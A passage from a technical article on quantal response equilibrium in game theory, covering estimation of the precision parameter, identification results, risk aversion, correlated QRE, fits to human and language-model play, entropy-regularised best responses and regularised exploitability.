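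The two methods can disagree sharply. By the payoff method, both players favoured the worse action in the last block, which would require a negative λ. Since λ cannot be negative, the estimate is zero, meaning random play. The other method gives an infinite λ for the same four periods.

Turocy also simulated 100 experiments of 50 plays each, with a true λ of 1.5. The equilibrium method's estimates averaged 1.50 and the payoff method's averaged 1.35. The equilibrium method gave the higher estimate in 86 of the 100 experiments. The payoff method probably gives lower estimates because observed frequencies differ by chance from the probabilities that players respond to. It treats this sampling error as part of the players' beliefs, which makes their choices look less sensitive to payoffs than they are.

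The bias is small compared with the spread of the estimates, which have a standard deviation of about 0.78 under both methods and range from 0 to above 5. Turocy's notebook is meant to repeat the exercise for two other games, but its code calls the Ochs game again, so the simulations demonstrate the bias for only one game.

### Any behaviour in one game can be a QRE

Both methods assume logit responses. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, asked what remains of the theory without that assumption. Their theorem has three premises:

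- The game is finite and its payoffs are known.
- Every player uses every action with positive probability.
- Each action's payoff receives a random shock with mean zero. For each player, the shocks are either independent across actions but free to have different distributions, or identically distributed but free to depend on one another.

Under these premises, any observed behaviour is an exact QRE for some distribution of shocks. Logit shocks are independent and identically distributed, and the theorem requires dropping only one of these conditions.

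A QRE is a fixed point, but shocks that produce the observed behaviour can be found for one player at a time. The observed behaviour determines the expected payoff of each action, so each player faces an ordinary choice between actions with known payoffs. The shocks then need only produce that player's observed frequencies.

In the last Ochs block, with payoffs in the running game's units, Row chose D with probability 0.545 although D's payoff was H = 0.106 lower than U's. Haile and colleagues construct the shocks as follows.

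1. Pick a number α between H and 2H, say 0.15.
2. Let the shock to D be +0.15 with probability 0.545, and otherwise −0.15 × 0.545/0.455, or about −0.18. Its mean is zero.
3. Let the shock to U be +0.02 or −0.02 with equal probability. Any size below α − H, here 0.044, would do.

When D's shock is positive, it exceeds 0.126, the sum of H and the largest possible shock to U, so Row chooses D. When it is negative, Row chooses U. Row therefore chooses D with probability 0.545, exactly as observed. For Column, R paid 0.09 less than L but was chosen with probability 0.715. Let R's shock be +0.15 with probability 0.715 and about −0.38 otherwise, and let L's shock be ±0.02 again. Both players' choice probabilities then match the frequencies that determined their payoffs, so the profile is a QRE. Shocks that take only two values have no density, but mixtures of normal distributions give the same result.

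Identically distributed shocks can do the same if they are dependent. Suppose U's shock is drawn uniformly from the interval between −κ and κ. D's shock is the same number plus 0.2, minus 2κ if that sum exceeds κ, so it has the same uniform distribution. Row chooses D unless the sum exceeds κ, which happens with probability 0.2/(2κ), so κ = 0.22 again makes the probability of D about 0.545.

A good fit in a single game is therefore no evidence for QRE in general, however many times people play the game, so any test depends on what the researcher assumes about the shocks. Haile and colleagues do not regard this as a criticism of the concept.

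### Restrictions that data can violate

The logit form is one such assumption. It allows only a single curve of profiles in the running game, but much more in other games. Haile and colleagues discuss a game with three actions per player in which logit equilibria hardly use one of the actions unless precision is low. The equilibria can split the remaining probability between the other two actions in almost any way that gives the better one the larger share. Much weaker assumptions than logit imply nearly the same restriction, so a good logit fit adds little in that game. Haile and colleagues recommend computing the range of possible equilibria before drawing conclusions from a fit.

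Regular QRE also restricts the data, because it requires the better action to have the higher probability. The first three Ochs blocks meet this requirement, but the last does not. Friedman and Mauersberger's symmetry condition is harder to meet, because it requires the player with more at stake to choose the better action more reliably. Only the third block satisfies it. In the first block, Row had 0.21 at stake and Column had 0.05, but Row chose the better action 53 per cent of the time and Column 63 per cent.

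Comparisons between games give further tests if the distribution of shocks stays the same when payoffs change, an assumption Haile and colleagues call invariance. For a player with two actions, it implies that if one action's expected payoff rises relative to the other's, the probability of that action cannot fall. With more actions, they can be ranked by how much their expected payoffs rose, and the total probability of the top one, the top two and so on cannot fall. The expected payoffs are calculated from observed play, so these tests don't require solving for an equilibrium.

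The same reasoning applies to one game at different times. Between the first and third Ochs blocks, U's payoff advantage for Row fell from 0.21 to 0.13, but Row's frequency of playing U rose from 53 to 61 per cent. No single distribution of shocks can produce both frequencies, although the discrepancy is small enough to be due to chance. McKelvey and Palfrey estimated a new λ for each block, which removes the conflict by letting the distribution change.

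Another test is to remove one of a player's actions. Under invariance, this should never make a remaining action less likely, provided the opponents do not change their play. Haile and colleagues suggest keeping the opponents' play unchanged by giving them payoffs that do not depend on the player's choice.

The cited evidence is mixed on whether a single distribution can explain behaviour across games. One distribution explained how claims in the traveller's dilemma respond to changes in the penalty. But Camerer, Ho and Chong found that a fixed distribution predicted poorly across a wider set of games, and most studies estimate a new λ for each treatment.

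### A failed prediction and its repair

Goeree and colleagues designed a game in which noise alone cannot explain a preference for safe choices. Payoffs are in cents.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| D | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

U and L are safe, while D and R can pay either 370 or 10. Let r be the probability of R and p the probability of U. D pays Row 170 − 320r more than U on average, and R pays Column 170 − 320p more than L. Suppose r were below 0.5. Then D would be better for Row, so p would also be below 0.5. But that would make R better for Column, so r would have to be above 0.5, which is a contradiction. Column therefore plays R at least half the time in every regular QRE.

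In six sessions with 68 people in total, Column players chose R only 35 per cent of the time, and they chose L more often than R in every session. This refutes regular QRE for players who care only about expected money.

Goeree and colleagues kept the logit model but replaced money x with the utility x^(1−a), where a higher a means more aversion to risk. They estimated a at 0.44 for this game, 0.42 for three of Ochs's games together, and 0.43 for four similar games from another study. The same people also chose between safe and risky lotteries without an opponent, and these choices gave a = 0.31. With the risk aversion and noise estimated from the lotteries, the logit equilibrium comes close to the observed play. Adding risk aversion to the model therefore has some support beyond its fit to the games.

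In Ochs's games, the logit model without risk aversion exaggerates how strongly Row responds to a higher payoff from U, and adding risk aversion corrects this error too. Risk aversion cannot replace the noise, because without noise Row would play U half the time whatever that payoff was. The noise estimates ranged from 0.010 to 0.150, varying much more than the risk-aversion estimates. Goeree and colleagues suspect that differences in payoff scales, subjects and procedures explain the variation in noise.

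### Rival models

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017), in *Predicting human behavior in unrepeated, simultaneous-move games*, compared QRE with level-k, cognitive hierarchy and two other models of human play. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, cite that work as evidence that non-equilibrium models can predict people's choices better than equilibrium models. People who play a game only once have no chance to learn how others behave, so we have less reason to expect their beliefs to be correct.

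A newer rival drops QRE's assumption that players randomise independently. It builds on correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a profile of actions and privately tells each player which action to take, and no player can gain by disobeying. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) allows a limited gain from disobeying. For each player and each recommended action, this gain multiplied by the probability of the recommendation cannot exceed a number called the slack. The correlated QRE is the distribution over profiles with the highest entropy among those that satisfy these limits. It exists and is unique for any set of slacks.

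Zhao and colleagues fitted the model to Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura's data on twelve games with two actions per player. The data come from 108 groups of eight people who played 200 periods each. The table gives the average KL divergence of the fitted distribution from the observed one.

| Model | Fitted parameters | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0 | 0.0847 |
| Logit equilibrium | 1 | 0.0093 |
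| Correlated QRE, one common slack | 1 | 0.0072 |
| Correlated QRE, a slack for each player and action | 4 | 0.0040 |

The logit equilibrium, with one parameter per game, is about nine times closer to the data than Nash equilibrium. The full correlated model more than halves the remaining error, but it has four parameters to match a distribution with only three free probabilities. Zhao and colleagues measured fit on the data they used for estimation, which favours the more flexible model. Comparing logit with the one-slack version of the correlated model is fairer, and that version's advantage is modest. It fits better than logit in six games and worse in five, with one tie.

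### Language models and mixed play

Zhao and colleagues also collected 201,600 decisions in these twelve games from six OpenAI language models, ranging from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5. Each request showed the payoffs and asked for a single action, with no history or information about the opponent. For play between two language models, the mean divergence was 0.243 for the logit equilibrium and 0.235 for the full correlated model. Both divergences are far larger than those for people, and sampling error from 200 plays per pairing would account for only about 0.008. The language models had no shared signal to coordinate on, so the correlated model's small advantage probably comes from its extra parameters.

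For mixed play, the logit equilibrium did better, with 0.089 against 0.100. Zhao and colleagues constructed the mixed data by multiplying people's choice frequencies in one role by a language model's in the other, which makes the two players independent, as the logit equilibrium assumes. Because no person played against a language model, the result cannot show how the two would respond to each other.

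In seven two-player games with more actions (three to seven each), the correlated model fitted better in 111 of 147 pairings of language models. Logit fitted better in 24, and the other 12 were too close to call. Logit fitted better where GPT-5 models put 98 to 99 per cent of their play on the Nash profile of a three-action game, because a high λ can reproduce such concentrated play.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested predictions on new data. Seven language models, all since superseded, played 1,855 games of five kinds. In one kind, each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6, claims that number or a higher one, and decides which claims by the other player to challenge. The player with the higher claim earns 3 points. A player who catches a bluff gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4. A player who makes a false accusation loses 2 points and the accused gains 2.

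The estimates of λ in this game ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini. Pechon-Elkins and Chun fitted several models to 70 per cent of the games and used the rest to test how well each model predicted whether players with a number of 3 or less bluffed. The score is the average log-probability of each decision under the model, so values closer to zero are better, and a coin flip scores −0.693.

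| Language model | Bluff rate | Logit QRE | Constant bluff rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.732 | −0.693 | −0.620 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.711 | −0.680 | −0.608 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.630 | −0.691 | −0.650 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.291 | −0.693 | −0.605 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.109 | −0.693 | −0.363 |

The fitted QRE predicted behaviour hardly better than a coin flip, and a constant bluff rate that ignores payoffs beat it for every model. However, this "QRE" was not an equilibrium of the game, because it assumed a fixed rule for updating beliefs about challenges and its payoff formula credited players with the number they claimed, which the real game never awards. The result is evidence against logit responses to those assumed payoffs and beliefs, but it doesn't show how well a QRE computed from the true payoffs would predict behaviour.

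The other two language models are missing from the table because a limit on response length often left their answers empty. When an answer was empty, the software recorded a fixed action instead, which happened in 1,274 of 1,280 cases for Kimi K2 Thinking. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma it recorded empty answers as defections, and the first version of the paper reported λ = 1.10 for Kimi K2 from data in which 78 per cent of the answers were empty. The authors withdrew that estimate, which described the software's default rather than the model's choices.

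The wording of the instructions also mattered. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun replaced the original description of the bluffing game with a formal one, GPT-4o-mini's bluff rate rose from 8 to 67 per cent, while Claude Haiku's stayed at 59 per cent. The payoffs did not change, so QRE would predict no change for either model if the distribution of shocks were fixed and the equilibrium were unique.

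## How an entropy bonus changes the best response

Random shocks are not the only route to the logit formula. It also follows if players maximise exactly but value the entropy of their own strategy as well as their expected payoff. Player k's entropy-regularised utility is

u_k^τ(x) = u_k(x) + τS(x_k),

where S is Shannon entropy and the temperature τ is positive. Suppose τ = 0.25 in the running game and Column plays L half the time. Playing U for certain gives Row 0.5 and no bonus. Uniform play gives 0.3125 plus a bonus of 0.173, or 0.486 in total. A mixture that leans towards U gives Row more than either.

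### The soft best response

Hold the other players' strategies fixed and let v_a be the expected payoff of action a. The player chooses probabilities x_a that add up to 1 and maximise

Σ x_a v_a − τ Σ x_a ln x_a.

1. Attach a Lagrange multiplier μ to the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative for each action to zero gives v_a − τ(ln x_a + 1) − μ = 0.
2. Solve for the probability: x_a = exp(v_a/τ) × exp(−1 − μ/τ). The last factor is the same for every action.
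3. Choose that factor so that the probabilities add up to 1. The result is

x_a = exp(v_a/τ) / Σ_b exp(v_b/τ).

The strategy that maximises the regularised payoff is the softmax of v/τ, called the soft best response. It gives every action positive probability, because the slope of −x ln x grows without limit as x approaches 0, so shifting a little probability to an unused action always increases the regularised payoff. It is unique because expected payoff is linear in the player's strategy and entropy is strictly concave.

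Write Z for the sum in the denominator. Taking logarithms of the formula gives v_a − τ ln x_a = τ ln Z for every action. The regularised utility is the average of these terms, so its maximum is

τ ln Σ_a exp(v_a/τ),

the log-sum-exp value. With m actions, it lies between the highest v_a and that payoff plus τ ln m.

In the example, Row's payoff is 0.5 from U and 0.125 from D, so the soft best response is p = 0.818. This gives an expected payoff of 0.432 and an entropy bonus of 0.119, for a total of 0.550. Compared with playing U for certain, Row gives up 0.068 of expected payoff to gain the 0.119 bonus.

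A profile is a Nash equilibrium of the regularised game if every player's strategy is a soft best response to the others'. The logit equilibria of the original game satisfy the same condition, so the two sets are identical. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics*, state the equivalence for players with different temperatures. At τ = 0.25, the logit equilibrium of the running game is (0.611, 0.291). Column could gain 0.065 in ordinary payoff there by always playing R, but would lose more than that in entropy bonus.

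### Two kinds of best response

| | Best response | Soft best response |
|---|---|---|
| How many there are | Sometimes many, as for Row at q = 0.2 | Always one |
| Where they lie | At least one is pure | Every action has positive probability |
| As the opponent's play shifts | Can jump | Changes smoothly |
| Size of a payoff lead | Makes no difference | Log-odds equal the lead divided by τ |

As q moves from 0.199 to 0.201, Row's best response jumps from D to U, but at τ = 0.05 the soft best response raises the probability of U only from 0.494 to 0.506. The slope of the soft best response at q = 0.2 is 0.3125/τ, which grows without limit as τ goes to 0, so the smooth curve approaches the jump.

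In fictitious play, an old model of learning in games, each player best-responds to the average of the opponents' past play. *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2002) points out that behaviour in this model can never converge to a mixed equilibrium, because best responses are almost always pure. In the running example, the averages may approach p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, but Row still plays either U or D for certain in almost every round. With soft best responses, the players' actual strategies can converge too.

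Smoothness also limits the effect of payoff errors. If each estimated payoff is off by at most e, the log-odds between two actions in a soft best response are off by at most 2e/τ. The selected Nash equilibrium, by contrast, can jump in response to arbitrarily small payoff errors, as Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) show in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*.

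A soft best response also keeps every probability above a known minimum. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an action is least likely when it pays 0 and each of the other m − 1 actions pays 1. Every action therefore has a probability of at least

1 / (1 + (m − 1)e^(1/τ)).

With two actions, this minimum is 0.018 at τ = 0.25 and 0.000045 at τ = 0.1. The actual probabilities can be much higher. In the running game's logit equilibrium at τ = 0.1, the lowest is 0.22, because the payoff differences there are far smaller than 1. Gemp and colleagues use the bound to choose the temperature. For any c between 0 and 1, setting τ = 1/ln(1/c) keeps every probability in a logit equilibrium above c/m. They need this lower bound because the slope of entropy contains ln x_a, which is unbounded near zero.

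### One equilibrium or several

Each player has only one soft best response to any given play, but a game may still have several logit equilibria. Suppose x and y are both logit equilibria at temperature τ, and let v_k(x) be the vector of player k's expected payoffs at x. By the logit formula, v_k(x) equals τ ln x_k plus a constant that is the same for every action, and v_k(y) has the same form. Subtract one equation from the other and take the dot product with x_k − y_k. The entries of x_k − y_k add up to zero, so the constants drop out. Summing over the players gives

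Σ_k (v_k(x) − v_k(y))·(x_k − y_k) = τ Σ_k [KL(x_k‖y_k) + KL(y_k‖x_k)].

The right-hand side is positive unless x and y are equal. Two different equilibria can therefore exist only if the left-hand side is positive, which requires that actions tend to pay more when players use them more.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the two players' terms on the left cancel, so the logit equilibrium is unique at every positive τ. Cen, Wei and Chi attribute this uniqueness to the strong concavity that entropy adds (*Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, 2021). The unregularised game may have many Nash equilibria. For example, if all its payoffs are equal, every profile is a Nash equilibrium, but only uniform play is a logit equilibrium.

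The running game is not zero-sum, but a similar argument works. Let Δp and Δq be the differences in p and q between two supposed equilibria. Row's term on the left is 1.25ΔpΔq and Column's is −2ΔpΔq. Multiplying Column's equation by 0.625 before adding makes these terms cancel, and the right-hand side remains positive unless the equilibria coincide. Hofbauer and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games*, call such games rescaled zero-sum games. These games include every two-player game with two actions per player whose only Nash equilibrium is mixed.

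A high enough temperature guarantees a unique equilibrium in any finite game. The left-hand side of the equation is at most a constant times the squared distance between x and y, while the right-hand side is at least τ times that squared distance, so x and y must be equal once τ exceeds the constant. Hussain and colleagues give the sufficient condition τ > δ(N − 1), where N is the number of players and δ is the most that one opponent can change the payoff of any action by switching their own. This condition becomes more demanding as N grows, but *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) gives conditions that do not depend on the total number of players when each player interacts only with neighbours.

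A coordination game shows what can happen at lower temperatures. Two players each choose A or B and get 1 each if they match and 0 if they do not. If each plays A with probability s, a logit equilibrium requires

s = 1/(1 + exp(−(2s − 1)/τ)).

Uniform play (s = 0.5) solves this equation for every τ. When τ is below 0.5, the right-hand side is steeper than the left at that point, and two more solutions appear. At τ = 0.25 they are s = 0.979 and s = 0.021. Here δ = 1, so the general condition guarantees uniqueness only above τ = 1, twice the true threshold.

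Such games have a potential function, whose change equals the gain of whichever player deviates. In this game it is the players' shared payoff. Cen, Chen and Chi (2022), in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games*, obtain a potential for the regularised game by adding τ times the sum of the players' entropies. At τ = 0.25, this function has two peaks of height 1.010, at s = 0.979 and s = 0.021. Between them, at uniform play, is a saddle of height 0.847. Above τ = 0.5, the entropy terms outweigh the coordination payoffs, and the only peak is at uniform play. The simulations in *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) likewise produce a single resting point at high temperature and more varied behaviour below a critical temperature, which rises with the number of players.

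When a game has several equilibria, temporary noise can have permanent effects. Suppose both players in the stag hunt described earlier almost always hunt stag, and they keep adjusting towards their soft best responses as τ changes. When τ rises above 0.279, the stag equilibrium disappears and the players switch to hare. They keep hunting hare as τ falls back towards zero. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, prove that a period of exploration can cut payoffs by any factor in some games and raise them by any factor in others.

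### What the bonus means

*Reinforcement Learning* describes using the regularised equilibrium to model people and to design algorithms. Economists and computer scientists have interpreted the entropy bonus in several ways, all consistent with the same choice probabilities.

- **Noise.** The bonus summarises the effect of mistakes or of private tastes. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) describes a common version in which players err because they have limited experience, and precision measures how accurately they judge payoffs. It questions whether more experience can always raise precision. In the running game, for example, players who alternate soft best responses settle down only if τ is above about 0.36.
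- **A cost of control.** Hofbauer and Hopkins suggest that in matching pennies it is probably easier to play each side half the time than to play one side exactly once in 999 rounds. A player then pays for every departure from uniform play.
- **A taste for variety.** Players may like variety for its own sake or for what they learn from it. In Q-learning, where a player keeps a running estimate of each action's value, τ sets how much the player explores actions that currently look worse. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) proves that the resting points of this process at which players use every action are exactly the logit equilibria. Leonardos and Piliouras regard such exploration as rational, because information about untried actions has value.
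- **A computational device.** Cen, Wei and Chi add entropy to zero-sum games to make the equilibrium unique and easier to compute, then use a small τ so that the answer is close to a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

These readings give different measures of how well off the players are. At the logit equilibrium for τ = 0.25, Row's expected payoff is 0.247 and the entropy of Row's strategy is 0.668.

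| Meaning of the bonus | Row's welfare | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes, or a computational device | 0.247 | Expected payoff alone |
| Cost of control, zero for uniform play | 0.240 | Payoff minus 0.25 × (0.693 − 0.668) |
| Taste for variety, or private taste shocks | 0.414 | Payoff plus 0.25 × 0.668 |

Private taste shocks give the same total payoff as an entropy bonus because players tend to choose an action when its shock is favourable. If the shocks average zero, the expected payoff including the shock is exactly the log-sum-exp value.

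Different readings of the entropy term can lead to different decisions. Suppose someone has only one option and gets a second that pays the same. If the term reflects a taste for variety or private taste shocks, the second option raises their welfare by τ ln 2, or 0.173 at τ = 0.25, but under the other readings it adds nothing. We cannot tell which reading is right from choice frequencies alone, so a welfare claim needs other evidence about why people randomise.

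Randomness need not lower the players' expected payoffs, even when the entropy bonus is left out. At this logit equilibrium, Row gets 0.247 and Column gets 0.547, compared with 0.2 and 0.5 at the Nash equilibrium. However, Hussain and colleagues find games in which more exploration brings the players to an equilibrium but lowers their payoffs.

The readings can also predict different behaviour when a player moves more than once. In the earlier example, a person first decides whether to take A, and otherwise chooses between two equally good options, B and C. Agent QRE gives A a probability of 1/2. If the person instead receives an entropy bonus at every step, the later choice adds τ ln 2 to the value of declining A, and the probability of A falls to 1/3. *Bounded Rationality Equilibrium Learning in Mean Field Games* (2024) defines two separate equilibria for games with many steps, a regularised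 equilibrium in which players count future bonuses and a QRE in which they make noisy estimates of what each action is worth.

### Other bonuses

Entropy is one of many possible bonuses. The table shows Row's response for three of them, again with q = 0.5 and τ = 0.25.

| Term added to Row's expected payoff | Row's response p |
|---|---|
| Entropy: −τ(p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)) | 0.818 |
| Logarithmic: τ(ln p + ln(1 − p)) | 0.667 |
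| Quadratic: −(τ/2)(p² + (1 − p)²) | 1 |

All three are strictly concave, so each gives a unique response that changes continuously with the payoffs. The quadratic term allows pure strategies because its slope stays finite at the boundary. Entropy and the logarithmic term are steep, meaning their slopes become infinite there. *Smooth Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games with Perturbed Payoffs and Unknown Transitions* (2022) uses this property to show that responses stay away from the boundary.

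Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that a bonus of this kind can replace random shocks whenever the shocks have a strictly positive density and the choice probabilities are smooth functions of the payoffs. The shocks may be correlated across actions. For each such distribution, there is a steep, strictly convex cost V(x) such that maximising v·x − V(x) gives the same choice probabilities.

The proof starts from a symmetry. Raising the payoff of action j lowers the probability of action i by exactly as much as raising the payoff of i lowers the probability of j. The choice probabilities are therefore the slopes of a single function W(v), the expected payoff including the shock of the chosen action. The cost follows from W by a Legendre transform,

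V(x) = max over v of [v·x − W(v)].

For logit shocks, W is the log-sum-exp value and V is −τS, so the general construction gives back the entropy bonus.

Bonuses describe a wider class of behaviour than shocks do. With four or more actions, no distribution of shocks gives the same choices as the logarithmic bonus, because shocks restrict how choice probabilities respond when several payoffs change together. Suppose players choose each action with probability proportional to a positive weight that depends only on that action's payoff. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that only the logit version of such a rule can come from either shocks or bonuses. Luce's rule with powers of payoffs therefore comes from neither additive shocks nor a bonus of this kind.

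Players in the same game can also have different bonuses. In *Efficient Decentralized Learning of Generalized Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), each player maximises their own smooth regularised utility. An equilibrium exists under mild conditions, but uniqueness requires further assumptions, as it does for logit.

### Staying close to a reference strategy

An entropy bonus draws players towards uniform play. To draw a player towards some other reference strategy r, replace the bonus with the penalty −τKL(x‖r). The same Lagrange calculation gives

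x_a = r_a exp(v_a/τ) / Σ_b r_b exp(v_b/τ).

If r is uniform, the formula reduces to softmax. Otherwise, the player's strategy approaches r as τ grows, and the player never uses an action that has zero probability under r. For example, if Row's reference strategy gives U a probability of 0.1, then with q = 0.5 and τ = 0.25, Row plays U with probability 0.332, even though U's payoff is 0.375 higher than D's. In a regular QRE, Row would play U more often than D because U has the higher payoff.

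A reference strategy can represent habit or a tendency to choose actions that stand out. In *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023) develop a comparable model in which players choose some focal actions more often than their payoffs would suggest. They find that sets of focal actions based on regret predict relatively well which strategies people favour beyond their payoffs.

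Learning algorithms often use the player's own previous strategy as the reference. Cen, Wei and Chi combine an entropy bonus with a KL penalty of weight 1/η for moving away from the current strategy x. The new strategy is then proportional to

x_a^(1 − ητ) exp(ηv_a).

A small η changes the strategy only slightly, while η = 1/τ replaces it with the soft best response. In their algorithms, each player first predicts the opponent's next strategy and then updates against that prediction. In zero-sum games, if η is small enough, the bound on the KL divergence from the logit equilibrium is multiplied by 1 − ητ at every step. This factor doesn't depend on the number of actions, but it is closer to 1 at low temperatures, so convergence is slower there.

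The KL penalty has another use in risk-averse QRE, which *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (2024) introduced and Gonzales and colleagues use for learning. Each player imagines an adversary who changes the opponents' play to do as much harm as possible, but who pays a KL penalty, with weight 1/κ, for departing from their actual strategies. Working out the adversary's best choice turns the player's expected payoff into

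−(1/κ) ln E[exp(−κu)],

where u is the payoff of the player's mixed strategy against each possible combination of the opponents' actions. A small κ gives the ordinary expected payoff, and a very large κ gives the worst case. The player then also receives an entropy bonus or another strictly concave one.

Risk aversion of this kind can produce mixing without an entropy bonus. If Column plays L half the time and κ = 2, Row's best choice is p = 0.755 rather than 1. Against this strategy, the imagined adversary plays L with probability 0.2, which makes U and D equally good for Row. As κ grows, p falls towards 0.2, the strategy that guarantees Row a payoff of 0.2 whatever Column does. With the entropy bonus, Row plays both actions with positive probability at every κ. When players are risk-averse enough and their responses noisy enough, the equilibrium is tractable to compute in games with any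 number of players, unlike Nash equilibrium in general.

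## Regularised exploitability and how it differs from exploitability

At a logit equilibrium of the running game, both players can still gain ordinary payoff by deviating. A measure of closeness to logit equilibrium therefore has to count the entropy bonus as part of the gain. Player k's regularised gain is

ε_k^τ(x) = max over z of u_k^τ(z, x_−k) − u_k^τ(x),

and regularised exploitability is the largest of these gains over the players. Gemp and colleagues call it entropy regularised exploitability. Ao, Cen and Chi (2022), in *Asynchronous Gradient Play in Zero-Sum Multi-agent Games*, call it the QRE-gap and ordinary exploitability the NE-gap, and Cen, Chen and Chi use the same pair of names.

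### The gain as a divergence

In a finite game, the regularised gain has a closed form. Let v_a be player k's expected payoff from action a, let b_k be the soft best response, and let Z be the sum in the denominator of the softmax. The softmax formula gives v_a = τ ln b_ka + τ ln Z. Substituting this into the regularised utility gives

Σ x_ka v_a − τ Σ x_ka ln x_ka = τ ln Z − τKL(x_k‖b_k).

The highest attainable value is the log-sum-exp value, τ ln Z, so the regularised gain is

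ε_k^τ(x) = τKL(x_k‖b_k).

The players' regularised gains are therefore all zero exactly when every player plays their soft best response, that is, at a logit equilibrium. Cen, Chen and Chi derive the identity while proving a convergence theorem for potential games, but the derivation does not need a potential function.

Under uniform play at τ = 0.25, Row's soft best response is p = 0.818. The divergence of (0.5, 0.5) from (0.818, 0.182) is 0.258. Multiplying this by τ gives Row a regularised gain of 0.065, about a third of the ordinary gain of 0.1875. Column is already playing a soft best response and gains nothing.

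The regularised gain can also exceed the ordinary one. At (U,R), Row gets 0 and could get 0.25 by switching to D, so the ordinary gain is 0.25. For a pure strategy, the divergence is −ln of the probability that the soft best response gives to the action played. Here that probability is 0.269, and multiplying the divergence by the temperature gives a regularised gain of 0.328. This gain is larger because switching to the soft best response would give Row an entropy bonus as well as a higher expected payoff.

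The same identity holds when a KL penalty towards a reference strategy replaces the entropy bonus, because the reference probabilities cancel. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) applies the identity separately at each state and stage of a game with several moves, and writes the penalty weight as 1/η.

A small regularised gain also means a player's strategy is close to the soft best response. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute differences between the probabilities in x_k and b_k add up to at most √(2ε_k^τ/τ). Ordinary exploitability gives no such bound. For example, at q = 0.2, Row's ordinary gain is zero whatever Row plays.

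### How the two gains bound each other

If player k switches from x_k to another strategy z, the regularised gain is the ordinary gain plus τ(S(z) − S(x_k)). The entropy S(z) lies between 0 and ln m_k, where m_k is the number of player k's actions. The regularised gain is therefore at most τS(x_k) below the ordinary gain and at most τ(ln m_k − S(x_k)) above it.

1. Let z be an ordinary best response. Switching to it gains ε_k in ordinary payoff and changes the bonus by at least −τS(x_k). The best regularised gain is at least as large, so ε_k^τ ≥ ε_k − τS(x_k).
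2. Let z be the soft best response. Switching to it gains at most ε_k in ordinary payoff and changes the bonus by at most τ(ln m_k − S(x_k)), so ε_k^τ cannot exceed the sum of the two.

Together,

ε_k − τS(x_k) ≤ ε_k^τ ≤ ε_k + τ(ln m_k − S(x_k)).

The log-sum-exp value shows where in this range the regularised gain falls. If g_a is the amount by which action a pays less than the best action, then

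ε_k^τ = ε_k − τS(x_k) + τ ln Σ_a exp(−g_a/τ).

When all actions have the same payoff, the last term is τ ln m_k and the regularised gain equals the upper bound. When one action has a much higher payoff than the others, the term is almost zero and the regularised gain is close to the lower bound.

At a logit equilibrium the regularised gain is zero, so the left-hand inequality gives ε_k ≤ τS(x_k) ≤ τ ln m_k. A logit equilibrium is therefore a Nash equilibrium to within τ ln m, where m is the largest number of actions any player has. *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Non-Monotone Games over the Simplex* (2025) uses this bound to search for approximate Nash equilibria through logit equilibria.

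An algorithm normally stops before it reaches an exact logit equilibrium, so a bound on exploitability must include both the remaining regularised exploitability and the error from the temperature. Ao and colleagues set τ = ε/(2 ln m) and run their algorithm until regularised exploitability is at most ε/2. The temperature adds at most another ε/2, so exploitability is at most ε. Gemp and colleagues use the sum of ln m_k over all players instead of the largest ln m_k, because their proof bounds the total of the players' gains. With seven players and two actions each, their temperature term is seven times as large as it needs to be to bound exploitability alone.

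### Opposite rankings

| Profile in the running game | Exploitability | Regularised exploitability at τ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform play (0.5, 0.5) | 0.188 | 0.065 |
| Logit equilibrium (0.612, 0.291) | 0.065 | 0 |
| Nash equilibrium (0.5, 0.2) | 0 | 0.048 |

At the logit equilibrium, Row can gain at most 0.044 in ordinary payoff by deviating, and Column at most 0.065. Both gains are below the guaranteed upper bound, τ ln 2 = 0.173. Replacing ln 2 with the entropy of each player's actual strategy lowers the bound only to 0.167 for Row and 0.151 for Column.

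At the Nash equilibrium, L and R give Column the same payoff, so Column's soft best response is to play each half the time. Column instead plays R with probability 0.8, which reduces its entropy bonus by 0.25 × 0.193 = 0.048 without raising its payoff. Row is also indifferent but already plays uniformly, so Row's regularised gain is zero.

The Nash equilibrium has lower exploitability than the logit equilibrium but higher regularised exploitability. An algorithm that starts at the Nash equilibrium and reaches the minimum of regularised exploitability will therefore increase exploitability from 0 to 0.065.

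The two measures differ by at most τ ln m at any profile, so they can rank two profiles in opposite orders only if the profiles' exploitabilities are within 2τ ln m of each other. The difference also depends on the kind of equilibrium. If defecting always gives a payoff 1 higher than cooperating, mutual defection has a regularised exploitability of only 0.0045 at τ = 0.25, because the soft best response is to defect 98 per cent of the time. The difference is larger at mixed equilibria in which an indifferent player is far from uniform play, as Column is.

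### The duality gap in zero-sum games

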